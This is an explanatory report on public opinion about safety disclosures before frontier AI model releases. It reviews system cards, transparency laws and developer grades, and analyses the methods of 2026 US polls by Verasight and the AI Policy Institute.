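# Public preferences for safety disclosures before frontier AI model releases

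## Safety disclosures before a release, and how preferences about them are measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release one, they test what it can do, add safeguards, and decide how much of this to make public. A safety disclosure is information about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or past accidents that its developer gives to the public or to a government. Disclosure was voluntary for years, but lawmakers in several places have now made some of it compulsory. Pollsters have also begun to ask people what they would want to know before a frontier model is released.

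Pollsters who ask about each kind of disclosure separately learn little about which one people would keep if they could not have them all, because someone who favours one usually has no reason to oppose another. Researchers do not seem to have run a ranking study or trade-off experiment on frontier-model disclosures, so some of the evidence comes from related questions, such as which AI risks the public most wants companies to test for.

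### What a developer can disclose

Most pre-release disclosure takes the form of a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its researchers reviewed system cards from OpenAI and its rivals, including the card for GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship model when they stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

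Much of the card consists of evaluation results, which come from tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one biology test, OpenAI took 52 laboratory protocols, asked three troubleshooting questions about each, and compared the model with 12 people with PhDs. The questions were hard enough that the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. For cybersecurity, the company ran the model through 15 simulated attacks on computer networks and had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software.

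OpenAI also names third-party evaluators, meaning organizations other than the developer that tested the model. For GPT-5.5, these were the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the security company Irregular. OpenAI also describes layers of protection against misuse and a bounty for people who find ways around the biological safeguards after launch.

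Disclosures also give the developer's reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in both biological and cyber capability, below the "Critical" level of its own risk framework. On cybersecurity, it argued that the model could not, by itself, build a complete working attack on well-defended real-world targets. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model gives a clearer example of remaining risk, which is the risk left once safeguards are in place. Like OpenAI, Meta was assessing its own product. It judged that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological misuse, and that safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

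Developers can also disclose whether the released model is the version that was tested, though few members of the public would think to ask. OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that went through the final round of tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round but described the changes.

The public mostly learns about past incidents by another route, through incident reports, which are notices that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Outsiders compile the best-known collections of these reports. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the university's yearly review of the field, editors of the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The editors review submissions that draw on the work of journalists and academics, so the total leans towards English-language and high-profile cases. The category is also broad,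 with Stanford's examples ranging from a chatbot praising Hitler to romance scams with deepfake videos. Anyone who wants one developer's accident record would have to pick out the relevant cases.

Developers withhold a good deal of information, partly for security reasons. They rarely publish what they invest in protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and such details would be useful to a thief. The GPT-5.5 biology tests include 350 virology questions that SecureBio keeps private, because the results would be uninformative if a model had seen the answers in training. Other omissions look more commercial. Stanford HAI found large gaps in disclosure about training data and computing resources, which competitors would like to know about. Outsiders often cannot tell what a gap means. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its researchers struggle to distinguish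 poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

### Testing, reporting, publishing and gating

Polls often combine four practices: a developer or an outsider tests a model, the developer reports the results to a government, the developer publishes them, and a company or a government makes release depend on the results, which this field calls gating.

Testing a model, disclosing the results and blocking a release can each happen without the others. A company can test a model without disclosing that it did, or give the results to officials in confidence. It can publish alarming results and release the model the same day. A government could in principle block a release based on tests that the public never sees.

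A pollster might ask whether companies should have to "test powerful AI models and share the results with the government before release". A respondent who wants testing but distrusts the government may well say yes. So may a respondent who assumes that officials could stop a dangerous model, although the proposal gives them no such power. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as a common problem with short polls. When one question combines several ideas, the pollster cannot tell which of them people were answering.

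The distinction matters most for gating, because developers' promises have been least stable there. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Governments can also intervene, sometimes only after a model is released. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

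### What the law asks for

Before California legislated on the subject, Anthropic said in a statement on a draft report by a California working group that frontier developers were not required to have a safety policy or to document their tests publicly, "and therefore not all companies do".

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 changed that. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, all three laws require a large frontier developer to issue a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps the developer took to follow its own safety framework. The Illinois law also requires independent audits. New York's law is not yet in force; *New York Finalizes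 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027.

This is a fairly modest duty to publish, and summaries are enough. The developer may issue the report when it deploys the model, which can leave the public no time to object. The provision also does not set a standard that a model must meet before release, so a transparency report does not provide what voters ask for when they tell pollsters that dangerous models should stay off the market.

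The European Union's AI Act places safety obligations on general-purpose models, and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under Measure 3.2 of the code, signatories commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art and suited to the risk in question, including some open-ended testing. They must also aim for results that others could reproduce. The measure does not by itself determine who can read the results.

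### How much developers disclose

AI companies were less open in 2025 than in 2024, by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in 2023, scores companies out of 100 for openness. Stanford HAI gives the average score as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The score covers training data, computing resources and effects after release as well as safety, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies published fewer safety tests.

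The Stanford team also checked which public benchmarks developers report for seven leading models of late 2025. Nearly all gave scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Most results for benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Developers do run internal safety tests, as the team points out, but they seldom report the results on a common scale. A reader comparing two system cards may therefore be unable to tell which model is safer.

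In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers. The last column below, based on the institute's evidence sheets, shows only whether each company reported any test for biological or chemical risk with its flagship model.

| Developer and model | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Reported biological or chemical risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | B+ | C+ | Yes |
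| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | D | F | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D | F | None found |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D- | F | None found |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | D- | F | None found |

I would not lean hard on the information-sharing grades.

The ten indicators behind them include a company's stance on AI legislation and whether it filled in the institute's questionnaire, neither of which is a safety disclosure. The experts also chose their own weights. The last column is cruder but measures disclosure more directly, and by that measure four of the nine developers reported nothing.

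The reviewers found that almost no company, even among the leaders, obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer payment to outside testers. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". In a poll question or a law, "before release" can therefore mean well after a company's staff have started using the model.

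### Support, importance, rank and trade

Surveys record stated preferences, which are what people say they want rather than what they do. Within that limit, a survey can measure at least four things.

Pollsters usually measure support for a proposal with a support rating, in which respondents rate one proposal at a time on a scale from support to oppose. Respondents can support every proposal, and some will agree with nearly anything a pollster proposes, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. A forced choice limits this by requiring respondents to pick one of two or more options.

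Importance is how much the proposal matters to the person. Researchers can ask respondents to rate the proposal's importance, though people tend to rate most good things highly. Researchers can also ask respondents to pick a few priorities from a longer list.

A rank order lists items from most to least wanted. Sorting fifteen items by hand is tedious, so researchers ask people which of two items matters more (paired comparison), or which items in a short list matter most and least (best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff). They then work out the full order from many such choices.

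Willingness to trade is how much of one thing a person would give up to get another. Researchers usually measure it with a conjoint experiment. They ask people to choose between packages whose features vary at random, then estimate how each feature affects the choices.

Questions about support, importance, ranking and trade-offs can give different pictures of the same person's preferences. For example, a woman might support publishing both test results and accident records, and call both very important. She might rank accident records higher, yet accept less detailed records if an outside body did the testing. A poll that found 90% support for each proposal would not capture how important she considers them, how she ranks them, or what trade-off she would accept.

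### Samples and margins of error

Pollsters question a sample to draw conclusions about a population. Even with random selection, chance makes the sample differ somewhat from the population, and the margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. At the customary 95% confidence level, the margin for a share p in a sample of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 people split evenly, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. The 95% means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true figure.

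The margin of error is wider for subgroups. It is about 6 percentage points for 250 people within that sample, so a modest gap between older and younger respondents, for example, may be noise. A sample of 50,000 brings the margin below half a point, but this reduces only chance error, not the bias from leaving out people whose views differ from those of the respondents.

Pollsters try to correct such gaps by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others. If men make up 49% of the population and 40% of the sample, each man's answer counts as about 1.2 answers. Weighting works for traits the pollster has measured, such as age, sex and education, but it cannot correct for a sample's unusual interest in technology if nobody asked about it.

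This is the main worry with opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys instead of being chosen at random. The formula above assumes random selection, so a margin of error on an opt-in poll is an approximation that depends on how well the weighting worked. Careless answers add further error. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew Research Center's finding that 4 to 7% of respondents in online opt-in polls give bogus answers that lean systematically positive. In a poll on whether people support a safety rule, such answers inflate support.

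### Knowledge and wording

The GovAI review is the best general guide to problems with polls on AI. It covers mainly North America and Europe and draws on a database of 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023. Most of these studies are academic, so the figures on survey practice below may not hold for commercial polls taken in 2026.

People know less about AI than they report. In a 2018 US survey, only 28% of adults identified Netflix or Amazon recommendations as a use of AI. Familiarity has grown since then, especially with chatbots, but researchers mostly ask respondents to rate their own knowledge, which is a weak test. In 2022 Ipsos found that 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a political candidate the pollsters had invented. Only 11% of the AI questions in the database had a "don't know" option. Somebody who has never heard of a system card can still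 say companies should publish one, and without that option the pollster can't tell a guess from a settled view.

The meaning of "AI" varies between people and over time. Researchers have used the word for driverless cars, facial recognition, chatbots and computing in general, and in one British survey a quarter of respondents took it to mean robots. If two polls ask an identically worded question five years apart, their respondents may still have different things in mind. "Powerful AI models" is also ambiguous unless the pollster explains it, and the explanation can shape the answer.

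Question wording can change whether optimists or pessimists about AI appear more numerous. In May 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked people to score AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and 41% gave a positive score while 27% gave a negative one. The same month, YouGov asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's impact, and 35% were pessimistic while 19% were optimistic. The samples also differed, so wording may not account for the whole reversal.

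Earlier questions can also affect answers. Dreksler and colleagues note that asking about crime rates can affect how safe people say they feel, and opening a poll with a list of AI accidents would probably have a similar effect. The cleanest way to measure such effects is a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so any difference in answers beyond the margin of error comes from the wording.

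## Support ratings: the Verasight poll of June 2026

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) collected support ratings for three proposed rules, two of which are similar to the disclosures in a system card. Verasight, a US polling company, surveyed 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, and sponsored the poll itself.

Verasight recruits some of its panel at random, through postal addresses and text messages, and others through targeted online recruitment. It weighted the answers to match the US population on traits including age, sex, race, income, education, party and 2024 vote. It reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Because it recruited some members online, the warning about opt-in panels also applies here, though less strongly.

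The poll coincided with a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, Fable 5, which the Commerce Department suspended that month. Some respondents probably had the dispute in mind, although their later answers show that many had not followed it.

### Three proposed rules

Respondents said whether they strongly supported, supported, opposed or strongly opposed each of three regulations. The first would make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The second would make them "have their most powerful AI systems reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The third would let the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk".

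| Proposed rule | Strongly support | Support | Total support | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results | 55% | 34% | 89% | 11% |
| Independent review before deployment | 53% | 36% | 89% | 12% |
| Federal power to block a risky system | 45% | 36% | 81% | 19% |

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a data note from July, reports 80% support for the blocking power. The difference is due to rounding.

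Neither of the first two items quite describes a pre-release safety disclosure. The publication item sets no deadline, so a company could comply by posting its results a year after launch. The review item applies before deployment but doesn't require the findings to be published. A respondent who supports both may be picturing an independent report that comes out before the model does, which Verasight did not ask about. The blocking item doesn't specify who would find the risk or how serious it would have to be. Almost any product poses some risk, so respondents had to set their own threshold.

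Older adults supported publication more strongly than younger adults and were less likely to oppose it. Among adults under 30, 47% strongly supported it and 17% opposed it, compared with 63% and 4% of those aged 65 and over. If each group had about 300 members, the margin of error on the 16-point gap in strong support would be about 9 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. Verasight's breakdown by age does not separate the effect of age from that of experience with AI, and 34% of the oldest group never use AI tools, compared with 16% of the youngest.

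Support differed little by party. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported publication, while 91% and 87% supported independent review. The federal blocking power had less support, at 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans.

This agreement may be partly due to the form of the question. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found a much wider party gap that summer. It offered a middle answer, asking whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Some 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said too little, and another 31% of Republicans said about the right amount. The two polls do not contradict each other, because people can be content with the current level of regulation and still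 support a sensible-sounding rule.

### Two proposals at 89%

Publication and independent review tie for the highest support in the table, but support ratings don't show which rule people prefer. If 890 of 1,000 people supported both rules, the table would look the same whether all 890 were willing to give up publication to keep independent review or all preferred the reverse.

When nearly everyone answers near the top of a scale, differences between items have little room to appear, which researchers call a ceiling effect. The share of strong support leaves more room for differences, but the gap here is only two points, 55% against 53%. The same people rated both items, so the gap's margin of error depends on how many of them strongly supported only one of the two. If 15% did, the margin would be about 2.2 points, slightly more than the gap.

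There is some reason to expect respondents to prefer an outsider's review to a company's account of its own tests. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% of respondents thought the main purpose was to benefit the companies and 9% thought it was to protect the public. People that suspicious may well prefer the outside review, but they can't express a preference between the two in a support rating.

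The lower figure for blocking is more informative, since chance cannot plausibly explain an eight-point gap. But the blocking item differs from the others in several ways. It involves the federal government, allows someone to stop a product, and covers any AI system rather than only the most powerful. Some respondents may have objected to federal involvement rather than to blocking itself.

Specialists' support was also near the top of the scale three years earlier. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere about 50 statements on what leading AI developers should do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) On average, the experts agreed with all 50. Seven practices, including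 risk assessment before deployment and third-party audits of models, each had 98% agreement, which in a group this size means all but one person.

These experts could choose a midpoint or "I don't know", so ceiling effects can occur even when a survey offers those answers. The choice of statements can also contribute. Schuett and colleagues drew theirs from practices that companies already followed or planned, from published proposals and from conversations with colleagues, and such practices seldom have natural opponents.

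The experts' average scores distinguished the practices better than the agreement totals did. On a scale from −2 to 2, risk assessment before deployment scored 1.9, notifying a state actor before deployment scored 0.9, and notifying other labs scored 0.4. Reporting only that the experts supported all 50 practices would hide that they supported notifying a state actor much less strongly than assessing risk.

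### The missing "not sure"

Verasight's scale for the three regulations had no neutral or "not sure" option, so every recorded answer took a side. Respondents with no view probably leaned toward support, because the proposals sound prudent, the poll stated no downsides, and opposing regulation can feel like defending dangerous AI. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, also favors support.

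Other questions in the poll did let people say they had no opinion. One asked whom respondents trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. This is unsurprising, since only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's best-known product. But the question concerned one particular dispute, so the 56% probably overstates how many people lack a general view.

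A better guide is Verasight's broader question about who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure.

81% of respondents supported letting the government block a release over a company's objections, but only 49% gave the government the final say, even though a government with that blocking power would have the final say. Excluding respondents who were not sure raises the 49% to 77%, close to the support for blocking. The two questions are not identical, and someone might want a government veto only in extreme cases, but the calculation suggests that much of the gap comes from the answer options.

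Verasight's earlier report *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* describes a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults that offered a neutral answer and a "not sure" option. In that poll, 71% supported labels on AI-generated content, 6% opposed them, 15% were neutral and 8% were unsure. Among people who took a side, 92% favoured labels, so a pollster using a four-point scale without those two options could have reported a figure above 90% from much the same opinions.

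The lack of a "not sure" option could have greatly inflated the 89% support for publication without changing which side was larger. If 35% of the sample had chosen that option, as they did on the question about the final say, and supporters and opponents had switched to it at the same rate, 58% would have supported publication and 7% would have opposed it. If only supporters had switched, support would have dropped to 54%, still about five times the level of opposition.

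Another pollster found uncertainty on a similar scale. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 33% of respondents were not sure or gave no answer. The centre also interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, so many people had moved. Opinions on publishing safety tests may be even less settled than these opinions about AI in general.

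Acquiescence is harder to measure in the Verasight poll because all three proposals would add regulation. A pollster could test for it by adding an opposite proposal, such as a right for companies to keep their test results private, and counting the people who support both a regulation and its opposite. The poll also has nine agree-or-disagree statements about AI, again on a four-point scale. Agreement ranged from 41%, for the claim that AI is having a positive impact on society, to 73%, for the claim that it threatens human connection. At most 41% of respondents can have agreed with all nine, and the true share is surely much lower. So a habit of agreeing may add something to the 89%, but it cannot account for most of that figure.

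The trust question was also limited because it offered only the government and Anthropic, leaving out the independent evaluators whom 89% of the same respondents wanted to review models. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND. They examined separately whether people wanted oversight of the most powerful AI systems, which respondents very strongly favoured, and what kinds of institution people would trust to provide it.

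When a survey includes independent experts as an option, they can rank above both government and companies. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey in which 71% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom is a policy group with a stake in this debate, and trusting the industry in general differs from trusting Anthropic to judge its own model. Even so, Verasight's finding that twice as many people trust the government as trust Anthropic is weak evidence of whether they would rather have a third party judge the model.

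### A senator's name in the question

Verasight also ran a split-sample experiment on legislation that would make AI companies give half their stock to a fund owned by the American public, a far more drastic measure than a safety rule. The poll told 841 randomly chosen respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the legislation, and told the other 849 only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it.

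To judge whether Sanders's name lowered support for the proposal by five points, we need the margin of error on the difference, adjusted for weighting. Weighting increases the variance of an estimate by a factor called the design effect. For 1,690 people, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.4 points. The published margin of 2.8 points is 1.17 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 1.4. The weighted sample is therefore roughly as informative as a simple random sample of 1,200 people.

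The margin on the gap between the two halves is then:

1.96 × √(1.4 × (0.64 × 0.36/841 + 0.69 × 0.31/849)) ≈ 0.053

The margin of error on the 5-point gap is 5.3 points either way, so the true effect of the name could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 points to no loss. Without the design effect, the margin would be 4.5 points and the range would appear to exclude zero. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a reported gap of 5 points could be anything from about 4 to 6. Naming Sanders probably reduced support, but the poll does not establish that it did.

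This calculation assumes that the design effect is about the same in each half as in the whole sample. That was true of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, where the published design effects were 1.67 for the full sample and 1.67 and 1.66 for the two parts.

Sanders's name seems to have had a clearer effect on lukewarm supporters. The share who "somewhat" supported the proposal was 48% without his name and 40% with it, an 8-point gap with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with his name. Verasight reports that total support among Republicans was 59% without the name and 48% with it. If each half of the sample contained 300 to 400 Republicans, the margin of error on that 11-point gap would be 8 or 9 points.

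Both comparisons deserve some caution, because searching enough subgroups and answer options will turn up a few large gaps. But they fit a simple explanation, which is that many people who somewhat support an unfamiliar bill know only what the question tells them, and a famous name gives them something to react to. The poll named no sponsor for the three safety regulations, though a real bill would have one.

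On a four-point scale with no "not sure" option, 69% of respondents backed transferring half of every AI company's stock to the public. They may have meant it, but if a proposal this radical can reach 69% in this format, the 89% support for publishing test results is a little less remarkable.

### Proposals that people turn down

Fathom says that standard polling tends to find areas of "easy agreement", and that people's real preferences emerge only when a question involves some friction. Some sets of rating questions do involve friction, and the responses to them vary more.

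In *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper report a survey of 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York, who rated 18 AI proposals in March 2025. Support averaged 91% for measures to label AI-generated content and 38% for proposals to slow the overall pace of AI development. If respondents were selected at random, the margin of error would be at most about 6 points, much smaller than the 53-point gap.

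So support ratings can separate proposals if the list includes something that many people dislike. In this survey, a majority supported 17 of the 18 proposals, and 75% of all answers were "support" or "strong support". The results show that people like labels better than a slowdown, but they are little help in choosing between a test report and an accident record. Among liberal-leaning respondents, 80% of answers were favourable, compared with 67% among conservative-leaning ones. That 13-point gap is wider than the gap between the parties on any of Verasight's three regulations.

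*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a late 2025 survey of 1,928 UK adults that asked a more varied set of questions. The survey was run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker is an associate director, and she uses the results to argue for binding rules on AI. The institute asked about transparency separately from testing. Mandatory safety testing had 82% support, transparency about AI's costs to society, including its effects on communities and the environment, had 85%, and transparency about economic costs such as energy use had 82%. Both transparency questions were about AI's costs, so the answers are weak evidence of demand for the test results in a system card.

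Among British respondents, 89% supported a power to halt the use of AI tools that cause harm, more than supported testing or transparency, whereas the power to block a release came last in Verasight's American poll. The two countries' attitudes may differ, but the proposals do too. The British power belongs to "government or regulators", and the American one to the federal government alone. The British power also applies to tools already "found to cause harm", and stopping these is easier to support than blocking a system before release because it poses a risk.

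Parker also reports responses to statements that mention a trade-off. Most respondents (89%) agreed that AI products should stay off the market until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down", but only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules". Anyone agreeing out of habit would have accepted both statements, so the low figure is good evidence that most respondents were expressing a view.

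But the two statements are in tension, and at least 27% of the sample must have agreed with both, since 89% and 38% add up to 127%. A person could consistently want strict proof of safety and light rules on everything else. It seems more likely that some of them agreed with each statement without considering the other.

Support also depends on whether slower development is a side effect of a rule or its goal. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of the public wanted AI companies closely regulated, even if that slowed development. In Short and Casper's survey, which sampled a different country, 38% supported slowing AI down. Support was highest, at 89%, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, where the benefit was a product proved to be safe rather than a closely regulated company.

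Another approach is to give respondents an argument against the proposals. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that US survey respondents were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic AI regulations in the survey, which Congress was considering at the time. Support for regulating AI therefore does not depend on respondents being unaware of the case against it. But "harm innovation" and "slows things down" are vague drawbacks, and a respondent can accept either without knowing how long a delay would last or what they would have to do without.

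## Pre-release review in eight wordings: the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026

In the week before Verasight's poll, the AI Policy Institute asked American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Every question allowed "not sure", and six included an argument on each side. Majorities of between 59% and 78% supported oversight on all eight questions, according to the institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

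The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited them from opt-in web panels, weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Its reported margin of error of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, so the sample is roughly as informative as a random sample of 540 people.

Daniel Colson founded the institute to advocate for oversight of AI, with a focus on catastrophic risks. It says the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it uses polls to press lawmakers to act. The institute therefore has a stake in what its surveys find. It publishes the full wording and detailed results, so outsiders can check its claims.

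### The eight questions

The table lists the questions in the institute's numbering order. Questions 11, 12 and 31 each asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal, and the other five were forced choices between two approaches.

| No. | Oversight proposal | Argument for | Argument against | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Government experts test models for national-security risks before release | Catches serious risks before wide release | Too much government influence over companies; slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
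| 12 | Formal safety review before release | AI needs checks like other products that could affect public safety | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control over products | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| 13 | Required government review, against voluntary testing | None | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| 14 | More federal review before release, against helping companies develop AI quickly | Unreviewed models could create national-security risks | Companies should innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign rivals | 69% | 19% | 12% |
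| 15 | Formal review before wide release, against relying mostly on companies' own tests | Advanced models may need a review like the one for new drugs | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| 16 | Standards set by the government, against standards set by companies | The risks could affect the public and national security | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |
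| 26 | Mandatory safety and security standards, against no regulation | None | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 31 | A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Prevents large-scale harm and stops adversaries exploiting unsafe technology | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |

Question 13 is probably the fairest of the eight wordings. It describes required and voluntary review in similar terms, and both proposals were under consideration in Washington at the time. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%.

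None of the eight questions measures support for publication on its own. They concern testing, review or standards, and a government could adopt all of these proposals without making any results public. The phrase "transparency rules" appears only in two questions about data centres, in a list of guardrails that also includes worker retraining. The question closest to disclosure was about a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks to the government, which 69% supported and 14% opposed. But that bill covers disclosures by employees, often against their employer's wishes, to officials rather than the public.

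Question 31 also overstates what testing can do. It describes tests "to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors", but no test can ensure this. Some of the 71% may have been supporting the promised result. A survey can check for that by asking what people expect tests to achieve. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how human-like descriptions of AI affect opinion, includes such questions, for example how far testing can prevent people from being harmed.

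### Content, format and order

The institute says the range from 59% to 78% came from split-sample experiments, but its own tables contradict this. *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the wording and overall results, marks the questions that only some respondents saw, such as the one about which candidate people had voted for, but none of the eight oversight questions is marked this way. The detailed breakdown from the AI Policy Institute (2026) shows 1,007 answers to seven of them and 1,006 to the other, so practically everyone answered all eight.

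The gaps in support between the eight questions are hard to interpret because the survey did not randomly split respondents between wordings, and the questions differ in several ways at once. Question 11 describes testing by government experts under a cooperative arrangement, while question 31 describes a legal requirement for companies to test. Question 31 got 12 points more support, which could reflect who does the testing, the legal requirement, the arguments presented or the question's position in the survey.

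Question order may have affected these results. Question 11, the first about AI, got the lowest support of the eight, and the last two, questions 26 and 31, got the highest. If respondents saw the questions in numbered order, they had already considered three statements about keeping AI under human control when they reached those two, including one that described losing control of AI as "a serious risk". The institute says it used "neutral ordering" but does not mention randomising the order of questions or answers.

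In all five forced choices in the table, the lighter approach comes first and oversight second in the published order. If the survey software did not rotate the answers, any tendency to pick the last option would have raised support for oversight. That tendency cannot have been overwhelming, because in another question 71% chose the first option, keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the whole 19-point spread. Even if the answers to the highest and lowest questions overlapped as little as possible, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 6.5 points. At least 19% of respondents must have chosen mandatory standards without supporting federal testing. Smaller gaps are less certain. If a fifth of respondents changed sides between questions 13 and 14, the margin of error on that 4-point gap would be almost 4 points.

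Questions 12 and 15 come closest to testing whether question format affects support for a formal review before release. Question 12 asked people to support or oppose the review, while question 15 had them choose between it and light-touch oversight. Support was 65% and 68% respectively, or 77% in both when unsure respondents are excluded, so the format seems to have mattered little here. However, question 15 also added a comparison with new drugs, and people who had just supported a formal review may have wanted to be consistent.

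Some of the variation may come from who was in government. On question 11, 28% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans opposed federal testing, a 10-point gap that is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. Democrats generally want more regulation, but "the federal government" in June 2026 meant President Trump's administration, and only 5% of Democrats in the sample approved of his performance.

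The wording also seems to have mattered more to younger voters. Among those under 35, support ranged from 44% for a formal review process to 75% for mandatory standards, a spread of 31 points, compared with 20 points among those 65 and over. Mandatory testing had the second-highest support in the full sample but the second-lowest among under-35s, at 46%. That group had only 215 people, so each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points and the exact order is unreliable. The institute says its majorities hold across age groups, but neither a formal review process nor mandatory testing had majority support among under-35s.

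### Leaving out "not sure"

Verasight found 89% support for independent review before deployment, on a scale without a "not sure" option. The institute's three support-or-oppose questions are the best comparison. When unsure respondents are left out, support for federal testing is 59/(59 + 23), or 72%.

| Proposal | Support | Support among people who took a side | Support if everyone unsure were in favour |
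|---|---|---|---|
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 72% | 77% |
| Formal review process | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Mandatory pre-release tests | 71% | 85% | 87% |

Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap with Verasight's 89% from 30 points to 17 for federal testing, from 24 to 12 for formal review, and from 18 to 4 for mandatory tests. This closes about two-fifths to three-quarters of the gap, depending on the proposal.

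It assumes that unsure people would have split like everyone else if pressed. Verasight's format may have pushed them towards support instead, so the last column counts them all as in favour. Even then, support for federal testing would be 12 points short of 89%. The remaining gap must have other causes. Possible causes are that the institute gave arguments against its proposals, surveyed likely voters rather than all adults, and named the government as the tester, whereas Verasight described independent evaluators.

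Excluding unsure respondents does not explain why the eight questions got different answers. Support still ranges from 72% to 91%.

A change in the share of unsure respondents can also be mistaken for a trend in support. *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* (Transformer, January 2025) reported an earlier poll of 1,228 people that the institute ran for the news site. In that poll, 73% chose safety requirements, 7% chose no regulation and 20% were unsure. By June 2026, the share choosing mandatory standards over no regulation had risen to 78%, but among people who took a side, the share was 91% in both polls.

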